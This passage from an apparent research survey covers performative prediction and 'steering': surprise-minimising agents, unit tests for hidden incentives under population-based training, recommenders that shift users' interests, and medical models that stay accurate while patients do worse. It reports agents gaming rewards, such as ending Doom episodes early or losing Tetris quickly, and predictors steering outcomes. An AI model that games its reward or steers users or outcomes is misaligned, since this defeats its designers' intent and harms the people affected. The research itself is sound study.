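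With the first model, the labels become more uniform and so easier to predict, although the training does not reward this. The drift comes from how the model turns probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a model's outputs differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure of bias, and this gap does not grow with the dataset, the total drift cannot exceed δ(m + k)/m. When the model labels 80% of new examples, the limit is 5δ.

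Their experiments mostly fit this account. An image classifier that began with little bias drifted by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds, even when it labelled 80% of the new images. Another model labelled the gender of people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the activities with mostly women, 70% of the people were women, but the model initially labelled 90% as female, and 97% after 16 rounds. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, searching for the most probable text raised the average number of quotation marks per output from 2.5 to 5.7, while choosing words at random from the more likely options raised it only from 0.4 to 0.6.

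Hardt explains why human data stabilise language models that are repeatedly retrained. If the models reproduce their training distribution exactly and 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model, each round still removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model's text and human text. If developers also keep all the old data, progress is much slower, and halving the difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. With no human data, the model stays where it started. These results assume unlimited data, so they leave out the risk that models trained on finite samples of their own text gradually lose its rarer features.

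### Learning from a sample that reacts

Most of these theorems also assume that developers can see how the whole population responds. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what developers can infer from a sample when the sample, the population or both react to the predictions. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area.

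In the worst case, the test drivers make the predictions come true and everyone else makes them fail, so the model looks accurate during the test and performs badly after release. Low error in a test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy after release if the test's users could respond to the predictions.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how far the two error rates can differ, and these limits loosen as more of the sample reacts. They illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had at least one change in their records within two weeks. If those changes were responses to a model's predictions, a retrained model's expected logarithmic loss on the population would, with 95% confidence, exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this limit, and the reactions of 3% of the sample account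 for the other 0.29. For comparison, a forecaster who always gives a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

Retraining on a sample that has already reacted weakens the guarantee for the model itself, so the first model has the tightest guarantee. But each round also shows how many people respond, which improves the estimate of what will happen on release. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the first model and using later rounds only to estimate the response.

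## Simulated agents that act to reduce their own surprise

The models in the previous section changed their own data but were not rewarded for doing so. Researchers have also built simulated agents that can act and receive more reward when their observations are less surprising. Some of these agents learn to play video games well, and others stand still.

### A vehicle with a false model of the world

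Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the dark room objection with a simulated active inference agent, which minimises a weighted sum of its prediction errors. They concluded that the objection comes mainly from assuming that an agent should have an accurate model of its world, an assumption inherited from traditional cognitive science. This fits the earlier comparison, in which a dark room suited a creature with a learned model but not one with fixed expectations.

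In an earlier paper, *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, Baltieri and Buckley (2017) simulated a vehicle with two light sensors and two motors. In the vehicle's model, the light on each side determines the speed of the wheel on the other side. This is inaccurate, because light does not turn wheels, but the vehicle acts to make it true. When the light is brighter on the left, the model predicts that the right wheel will turn faster. The vehicle removes the error by speeding that wheel up, which turns it towards the light.

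The vehicle's free energy reached its minimum in under a tenth of a second, but the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the light, so arriving there did not reduce its error. The vehicle minimised its error by matching its wheel speeds to its sensor readings, which happened to take it to the light.

The same vehicle can also stay almost still. Its belief about each wheel's speed is a compromise between the speed it senses and the speed it should have given the light. When Baltieri and Buckley gave much more weight to the sensed speed, the vehicle kept believing it was at rest and hardly moved. Whether such an agent explores or stays still therefore depends on the model and weights its designers choose. In the earlier example, prior preferences similarly determined whether the creature left the dark room.

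### A reward for familiar states

The vehicle's model was fixed. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested agents whose model learns from what they see, which is the case where the dark room should be most attractive. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimising reinforcement learning", and it has two parts. A density model estimates how likely each state is, given the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode. A policy chooses the actions. After each action, the policy's reward for reaching state s at step t is

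r(s) = ln p_{t−1}(s),

where p_{t−1} is the density model fitted to all the earlier states. This is the surprise with its sign reversed. The software then adds the new state to the history and refits the model.

In Berseth and colleagues' version of Tetris, pieces made of three squares fall onto a board 4 cells wide and 10 high. The density model records how often each cell has been full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, the agent receives a penalty of 0.11 when it is empty and 2.30 when it is full. An agent that has mostly seen low stacks therefore receives a large penalty when the stack grows.

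The policy also receives the density model's current parameters and the number of steps so far, so it can learn how its actions will change what counts as surprising later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter. The inside is unfamiliar at first but soon becomes more predictable than the weather outside.

On its own, SMiRL's density model is an ordinary passive predictor. Only the policy influences the environment, and the researchers connected it to the controls and rewarded it for low surprise. SMiRL can therefore show which behaviour this reward favours in a system that can act, but it is not evidence that a passive predictor would develop such a policy by itself.

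Agents trained on this objective often performed well. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent no longer lost games and played about as well as an agent rewarded directly for not losing. In two levels based on the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and another kept its balance on a pedestal while the simulation threw boxes at it.

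The density model can start with data already in it. When Berseth and colleagues started it with pictures of a checkerboard, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to resemble one. When they started it with eight recordings of walking, a humanoid that also had a reward for walking learned faster and fell less often. In both cases the starting data acts as a goal, even though the reward from the density model is still only for familiarity.

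### Cheaper ways to avoid surprise

These agents sometimes behaved in ways their designers had not intended. In the Doom levels, they learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, because the next one would begin in a similar state. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by turning on "god mode", a cheat that makes the player invulnerable.

In Tetris, agents stacked pieces in a single tower so that the game ended early. The reward at each step was the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so a short game usually had a higher total reward than a long one. The researchers responded with "soft resets". When the stack reached the top, the board cleared, but the episode continued and the density model kept its history. The agent could no longer avoid future surprise by losing, so it had to learn to clear rows.

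The skilful play therefore depended on both the objective and the designers' removal of easier ways to satisfy it. This weakens the case that minimising surprise leads naturally to self-preservation. Unlike an animal, software can often start a new episode by dying.

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings can also easily reduce its surprise by looking at a blank wall. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a learned model of the world's hidden state and rewarded the agent for making the states it visited, as estimated by that model, less varied. Looking away should help less under this objective, because the agent stays uncertain about whatever is out of view. Their agents learned to find and control moving objects using only images and no task reward.

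### Why unstable worlds produce useful behaviour

Berseth and colleagues chose games in which things go wrong unless the player acts. To check this, they compared the entropy of the states visited by three kinds of agent: one that acted at random, one trained with SMiRL, and one rewarded for novelty. The table gives the results for Tetris and three Atari games, averaged over three runs. The scale differs between games, so figures should be compared only within a row.

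| Game | Random actions | SMiRL | Novelty-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 124.9 | 193.1 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 274.9 | 264.4 |

In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much disorder as an agent can create by trying, so a novelty-seeker can add little. A surprise-minimiser can remove a great deal of that disorder, but this takes skill because it must keep clearing rows. In Berzerk, SMiRL barely reduced entropy, while the novelty-seeker raised it by about 10%. In River Raid, entropy was slightly higher under SMiRL than under random play.

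*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) makes the contrast clearer with two small worlds. In one, a maze where nothing moves except the agent, the surprise-minimising agent learned to stand still so that it saw the same thing at every step. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a literal dark room.

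The other world contains butterflies that fly about at random, so standing still no longer keeps the view constant. The surprise-minimising agent learned to catch the butterflies. A butterfly equally likely to be anywhere on a 10-by-10 map adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of entropy, and catching it removes that entropy.

Catching butterflies earns points in this game, but the agent would have caught them even if they had been worth protecting, because its reward is for removing sources of variation. SMiRL showed a similar tendency in Assault, where it hid on the left of the screen and became good at shooting ships, and in Carnival, where it reduced the number of moving objects. This resembles the recommender that drives away users who are hard to predict. Whether removing a source of variation is useful depends on what the source is.

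### Active inference agents that settle for what they know

SMiRL is inspired by the free energy principle but leaves out the information-seeking term in expected free energy. Agents that include this term can also get stuck, depending on how their designers define and use it.

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, designed an agent that stores its model of the world as a graph and strengthens the connections that lead to correct predictions. Before it has a task, the agent prefers whatever transitions its own model already considers likely, averaged over the actions it might take. With that preference, the expected free energy of an action a reduces to

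G(a) = KL[p(next state | a) ‖ p(next state)],

which measures how much knowing the action changes the forecast of what comes next. An agent that minimises G picks the actions that make the least difference.

Suppose the agent is in the corner of a grid, where two of its four moves run into a wall and leave it in place. If it has been choosing moves at random, it has a 50% chance of staying put and a 25% chance of reaching each neighbouring square. G is then ln 2 for a move into the wall and ln 4 for a move out of the corner, so the agent minimises G by walking into the wall.

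The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(ζG), where ζ is a scaling parameter. With the conventional negative sign, ζ = −1, the agent in the corner now stays put two-thirds of the time. That makes staying even more expected, and so even more attractive at the next update. With ζ = +1, it leaves the corner two-thirds of the time. Pazem and colleagues propose this change of sign as an easy solution to the dark room problem. It reverses the objective, so the agent seeks out the transitions it would otherwise avoid.

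Pazem and colleagues derived the dark room case from the equations and ran the agents without a task only at ζ settings from 0 to +3. In a related experiment, they trained agents to reach food in a 3-by-3 grid, where several squares smelled the same, and counted how many correct predictions each agent made in a row. For agents with a goal, G is lower when the outcome is more uncertain, so a positive ζ favours certainty here. Agents at ζ = −3 averaged up to 69 correct predictions, agents that moved at random averaged 60, and agents at ζ = +3 averaged 28. The researchers suggest that the last group had no incentive to leave the area it could already predict, and so never learned the rest of the grid. If so, avoiding uncertainty made these agents worse at prediction.

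In a more extreme case, described in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built two nearly identical agents for a task based on images of simple shapes. The agent that maximised reward solved the task, but the one that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time and failed.

The difference was in the information term. As implemented, it rewarded the agent for keeping its forecast of the next hidden state close to its estimate after seeing the next image. By repeating one action, the agent learned to predict the result so well that the two nearly always agreed. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while the others had negative rewards. Champion and colleagues also showed in simulation that this term can make an agent lose information instead of gaining it. They note that an earlier agent with a different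 design solved the same task, so the failure does not apply to every version of active inference.

### Noisy screens and mixed objectives

Long before SMiRL, machine-learning researchers had tried the opposite approach, rewarding agents for reaching states they could not predict. The idea dates back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. This reward encourages exploration in environments where little changes, and the surprise-seeking agent in Hugessen and colleagues' maze learned to find the goal. But it can reward failure when the environment is unstable. Berseth and colleagues' novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off the cliff, and their Tetris agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them.

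The best-known failure is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent finds a screen showing random static and stays there watching it. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, explain why this happens. If each observation reveals which state the agent is in, the entropy of its observations is the entropy of the states it visits plus the average entropy of what it sees in each one. Let h_i be the entropy of the observations in state i. An agent that maximises the total, and can divide its time between states as it likes, spends a share

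e^(h_i) / Σ_j e^(h_j)

of its time in state i. Suppose there are ten rooms, nine of them unchanging, and the tenth has a screen with just ten pixels that each flicker on or off at random. The screen has 1,024 equally likely patterns, so the agent gives that room 1,024 times as much time as any other and spends 99% of its life there.

Rewarding the agent for information instead of surprise would avoid the problem in principle, because the agent learns nothing from random static. Fickinger and colleagues point out that this requires a good measure of what the agent's model has not yet learned, which is hard to get from a large neural network.

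Fickinger and colleagues had two policies take turns controlling the same body. The "Control" policy is rewarded for seeing less surprising things, and the "Explore" policy is rewarded when what Control sees during Control's turn is surprising. Explore gains nothing from static that Control can walk away from, so it has to find situations that are hard to bring under control. In their illustration, Control learns to pick up a key and lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects, so that Explore can't take their shared body inside. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this contest leads the agent to visit all the underlying states. In their experiments, the agent also explored better than those using earlier methods.

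Hugessen and colleagues use a simpler hybrid, in which an algorithm selects before each episode whether to reward or penalise surprise. It favours the option that changes entropy more from its level under random actions, as a fraction of that level. In Berseth and colleagues' Tetris results, this fraction would be 0.70 for minimising surprise and 0.09 for seeking novelty, so the algorithm would favour minimising surprise. In Berzerk, the fractions would be 0.02 and 0.10, so it would favour seeking novelty.

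Like the surprise-seeker, this adaptive agent consistently found the goal in the maze. The measure works less well when both drives have similar effects. On the small butterfly map, for example, avoiding butterflies changed the entropy about as much as catching them, although only catching them earned points.

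## Experiments that test whether a training method rewards steering

The agents in the previous section avoided surprise because their designers rewarded them for it. It is harder to tell whether a training method can teach steering when the designers want only good predictions. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this, which they call "unit tests" after the short checks programmers run on pieces of code. Each test keeps the task fixed and varies the training method. Steering is so easy in both tests that if a learner doesn't steer, the most likely reason is that its training hid the incentive.

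### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, a learner forecasts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the most accurate forecast for each. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a worse score on the second number now to make the first easier to predict later.

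Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero has an average total squared error of 2 per round. One that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes its error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Gradient descent doesn't lead to this lower-error strategy because it treats each round's outcomes as fixed. On average it moves the second forecast towards zero, whatever the effect on the first number.

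The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent therefore averages −0.5 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current round's reward, which should teach the agent to defect. Cooperation stands in for steering because the agent gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

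Plain gradient training passed both tests almost every time. For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. Policy gradients can still learn to steer in the ballot example, because there a forecast that steers improves its own score.

### Population-based training

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, one of the routes to steering that Hudson lists. This method trains many learners at once. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In these tests it ranked the learners only by their score on the last step of the interval. The loss and the rewards stayed the same.

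With this addition, learners often steered in both tests. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to steer, and a short interval gives the algorithm more chances to copy them.

One explanation is that selection covers a longer period than the training inside each learner. A learner's score on the last step depends partly on what it did earlier in the interval. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process, which adjusted each agent to increase its total reward over the interval. Over T rounds from the same starting point, always cooperating earns T/2 − 1 more than always defecting, so it earns less over one round, the same over two,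 and more over any longer interval. Some agents learned to cooperate under this arrangement, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this also resulted from a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so starts from a better position. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p even though each act of cooperation lowers the immediate reward by 0.5. Selecting agents by their latest reward can therefore favour cooperators without taking future rewards into account.

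They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the algorithm replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5. One round later both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0, and the algorithm begins replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

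### Q-learning and the correlation with past moves

Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation on its own with one-step Q-learning, which has no population and no second layer of training. The agent keeps an average of the immediate rewards from each action. It usually picks the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it picks at random. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, ten agents mostly cooperated.

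If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent that keeps defecting usually earns −0.5, because its previous move was usually a defection too. Once its average for defecting falls below its average for cooperating, it switches. It earns −1 in the first round of cooperation and 0 in each round after that while it keeps cooperating. Occasional random defections earn 0.5 each and raise the average for defecting until the agent tries it again, and a short run of defections then brings the average back down.

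In the cooperating agents, both averages stayed near −0.07, which means that about 7% of cooperative moves and 57% of defections followed a defection. These figures are consistent only if the agent cooperates about 86% of the time, which matches what the researchers saw. The agent judges each action by the rewards that have accompanied it, including the part that the action did not cause.

The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and began the first round as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. So a method that gives no weight to future rewards can still produce an agent that steers, but the experiment gives little reason to think that this is common. Evan Hubinger later published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma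 experiments.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and chooses what to put at the top of the page. If the top article interests the user, that type of user becomes more likely to return. Seeing the article also makes that type more interested in similar ones.

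The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the audience drifts under any training method. To test whether population-based training would increase the drift, they ran 20 trials with populations of 20 recommenders, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

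A better recommender might cause more drift just by showing people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with selection caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The greater drift above 60% suggests that more of their accuracy came from changes in the audience. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

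The paper describes its simulation as "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results held only if the audience began as a roughly even mix and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. The experiment therefore shows that selection for accuracy can increase steering, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

Other training methods could reveal the same incentive without selecting between recommenders. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training a recommender for long-term results gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

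### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment after each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating agent then gives up 0.5 reward so that the next agent in that copy gets an extra 1, which improves a rival's chance of surviving.

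This reduced steering to almost the level of plain gradient training in both unit tests. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and a one-step interval, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender, context swapping made little difference to the drift under population-based training, and it hampered learning when there was no selection. The copies of the site began with identical users but then diverged, so what a recommender learned on one copy could be wrong on the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for that setting. Context swapping also requires copies that don't influence each other, which a forecaster for a national election would not have.

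### Language models that prepare for later text

An equivalent test for a language model would measure whether it gives up accuracy on the next word to make later words easier to predict. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure this directly. Some experiments measure "pre-caching", which can look similar.

A language model computes internal values for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them again when it predicts later tokens. Training adjusts these values to help with the later predictions as well as the next one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and immediately retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". When a model has limited capacity, this preparation can make its prediction of the next word less accurate. The preparation isn't steering, because it doesn't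 affect what the later text will be.

Pretraining gives no reason to go further than this, because the next word always comes from a fixed document. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, and one of them leads to much easier text. Raising the predicted probability of that continuation from 50% to 60% increases the average loss by 0.02 nats and doesn't make the easier text any more likely to appear.

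Researchers can measure pre-caching by preventing errors on later tokens from influencing the values computed for earlier ones during training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares tiny models trained with and without this restriction on simple children's stories. The restricted models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, roughly the difference between guessing among 27 equally likely tokens and guessing among 13. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports informal experiments with larger models, in which the restriction reduced performance very little at 117 million parameters and more as models grew towards 1.5 billion. These results leave it unclear how much small models depend on pre-caching. Neither set of experiments could have detected steering, because the training text was fixed.

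Reinforcement learning removes that protection within a single answer. A reasoning model's words become input for its later steps, and the reward for the final answer affects the training of every step. The model could therefore learn to write things that make its later steps easier. This would often be useful, and it need not involve influencing anything outside the answer.

### A test for steering in InstructGPT

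*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* describes the most direct attempt so far, made in 2022. The researchers wrote more than 1,000 prompts that offered a model two answers, labelled A and B, and told it to choose between them with equal probability. One answer was harmless and the other was offensive or false. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, favoured the label of the harmless answer. The original GPT-3 models split their choices almost evenly, as did the InstructGPT models on control prompts.

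Since the labels are neutral, the researchers first thought that the models must be anticipating the text that would come after each label. They later realised that a model might instead have learned to avoid a label that appears next to offensive text. It also turned out that OpenAI had trained most of these models on human-written examples and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning on whole answers, which weakens the original reason for expecting them to look ahead. Even if the models did look ahead, the result would be evidence that they prefer inoffensive text, not that they prefer predictable text.

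The researchers planned a follow-up that would compare prompts where the model had to repeat the chosen answer with prompts where the label was enough. Looking ahead would matter more when the model had to repeat the answer. They also suggested a test closer to steering, using rare tokens that lead to very easy text. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data, and once it is followed by an odd symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". A calibrated model would give the symbol a probability of 0.01% after "this".

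Choosing the symbol would carry 9.2 nats of surprise. If ordinary text carries about 2.5 nats per token, the string of "a"s would make up for this within four tokens. A model that minimised the total surprise of its own writing would therefore choose the symbol and continue with the "a"s, much as the creature with a learned model stays in the dark room. To run the test, researchers would have to search the training data thoroughly. They would also have to count how often a model chooses the symbol, because language models sometimes get stuck in repetitive text for other reasons. Nobody seems to have published a result from this test.

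### Systems that predict themselves

Networks that predict their own internal activity provide clearer evidence. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), researchers trained networks on three classification tasks and trained some of them to predict their own internal states as well. Those networks became simpler, with a narrower spread of weights, and the effect grew as the researchers gave self-prediction more importance. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that simpler internal states are easier to predict.

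When a network makes a prediction p of one of its own internal values h, training to reduce the error (p − h)² adjusts both p and h, because the gradient reaches both. So ordinary gradient descent can teach a system to make its target more predictable when the target is part of the same network. A stop-gradient on h would remove this pressure.

Experiments on language models that predict their own behaviour are less clear. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to do this. The training might have made the model's behaviour more predictable, so they repeated their analysis on selected prompts where its behaviour was about equally varied before and after training. The results held, so greater predictability doesn't explain the model's success, but the analysis was not designed to show whether training had increased predictability.

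In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Each round of training fits the old data and then changes what the next data will be, as happens when developers retrain a public forecast. They do not report that the models' behaviour shifted towards being easier to predict, as steering would require.

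### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers reward forecasting models directly for accuracy, but the training gives the models little opportunity to steer outcomes, because almost all the questions are about events that are already over. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model that searches the web and is then rewarded according to its Brier score. To stop the model from looking up the outcome, its developers block prediction-market sites, filter out pages from after the question's cutoff date, and use a second model to catch any page that gives away the answer. They also hide market prices during training, so that the model's "only paths to reward are research and priors".

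In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model produced several forecasts for each resolved question from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers ranked pairs of forecasts by how close they were to the outcome and fine-tuned the model on the rankings. A comparison with models fine-tuned with randomised outcomes showed that the improvement came from the real outcomes and not just from exposure to more material.

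This kind of ranking can reward exaggeration even though the events are fixed. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, then six times out of ten a forecast of 100% will be closer to the outcome than a forecast of 60%. A model trained this way could therefore become overconfident without steering anything.

These models have also had little testing in settings where their forecasts might have effects. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that one model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments.

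Researchers could test this directly by simulating the ballot measure and training copies of the same language model in different ways. If the mathematics carries over, supervised training and GRPO should both bring the forecast close to the accurate 60%, while reinforcement learning in which each sampled forecast produces its own outcome should push it towards 80%. A control group of copies whose forecasts had no effect on the vote would show how much of any exaggeration came from ordinary overconfidence.

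## What deployed predictors and prediction markets show

Hospitals, websites and markets already use forecasts that people act on, so they are a place to look for steering outside the laboratory. A case would be evidence that real training can reveal an incentive to steer if the forecast changed the outcome, the changed outcome returned to the predictor as training data, and the predictor was selected because its influence made outcomes easier to predict. Most published cases establish only the first of these conditions.

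### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and staff follow up with them and prevent some readmissions. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may stop life-saving treatment for patients with poor forecasts, who then die as predicted.

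A predictive model can do harm without looking inaccurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to keep it for the patients a model predicts are most likely to survive six months. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who have worse prospects. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

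Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference for the first group but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% in the second.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
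| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the AUC rises because the outcomes of the two types of patient now differ more.

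The Brier score would not reveal the problem either. The model forecasts 70% survival for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones, and its average loss is 0.23 both before and after the change. If the centre then retrains the model, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 30% and the average loss falls to 0.21. The retrained model is more accurate than the original by both measures, and its forecasts will stay accurate as long as the centre keeps the policy.

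Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of patients. If a treatment never makes patients worse off, and doctors start giving it only to the group with the better forecast, the AUC cannot fall. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

The model would fail a calibration check at first, since only 30% of the patients with a 50% forecast now survive. But a good model can fail the same check. Suppose one group has a 40% risk of a heart attack and an equally large group has a 10% risk, and doctors use the forecasts to halve the higher risk. The model now overstates that group's risk, and its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, although 20 fewer people in every 200 have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it,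 it has not changed any treatment in a way that affected patients' outcomes.

These results concern hypothetical patients, so they show that accuracy can hide harm but not how often it does. Real hospitals do have policies that base treatment on predictions. For example, doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial-lung treatment to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen, and doctors would not find out whether improvements in the treatment had made it worthwhile for these patients.

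A prophecy can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died anyway, and the hospital's records look the same either way. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. But doctors probably had reasons for treating those patients, so their results may not apply to other patients.

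A well-known pneumonia study from the 1990s shows that doctors' judgements can distort the data before anyone uses a model. The researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom hospitals could treat at home. One of their models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because doctors considered these patients vulnerable and gave them more intensive care. If a hospital had sent them home because of the model's forecast, many would have lost the care that kept their risk low, and the forecast would have been wrong. Retraining would have corrected it, but only after patients had been harmed. If the model was retrained on only the latest data, it might have rated asthmatics low-risk again once they were back in intensive care, as in the earlier example of patients whose forecasts never settle.

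Nothing in these examples selects a model for making deaths predictable, but ordinary quality control could. Suppose a company sells the cancer model to two hospitals. One uses it only to inform patients, and the other uses it to withhold radiotherapy. If the company keeps whichever version has the higher AUC after a year, it keeps the one that causes deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend instead that hospitals randomly choose which care-givers have access to a model, then compare their patients' outcomes.

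### How much a ranking changes what people click

Websites can run such randomised tests cheaply, and the effects of their predictions on clicks are large. *Performative Power* *(2022)* proposes a way to measure them. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

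Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm made change f, and dist measures how different the two are. Testing any single change gives a lower limit on P, because some other change might have a larger effect.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine's ranking affects what people click, without the search companies' help. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results before the page appeared, and 85 volunteers used it for five months. The analysis covered about 45,600 clicks, nearly all on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points.

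Adding adverts and shopping boxes to the page and moving the top result down one place had a larger combined effect, cutting that result's clicks by 66%. This estimate is less certain because it comes from the roughly 3% of clicks that were on searches where a shopping box appeared. The volunteers were also people the researchers had contacted personally, although the European Commission found a similar effect for a two-place drop in British data.

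Whichever result the extension showed first usually got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. If a search engine put the wrong result first, its clicks would appear to confirm the ranking. Google's original order was still informative, since its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed there.

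The effect of position also depends on what people are looking at. *Performative Power* uses an earlier study of search adverts, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21% over the second slot's usual rate.

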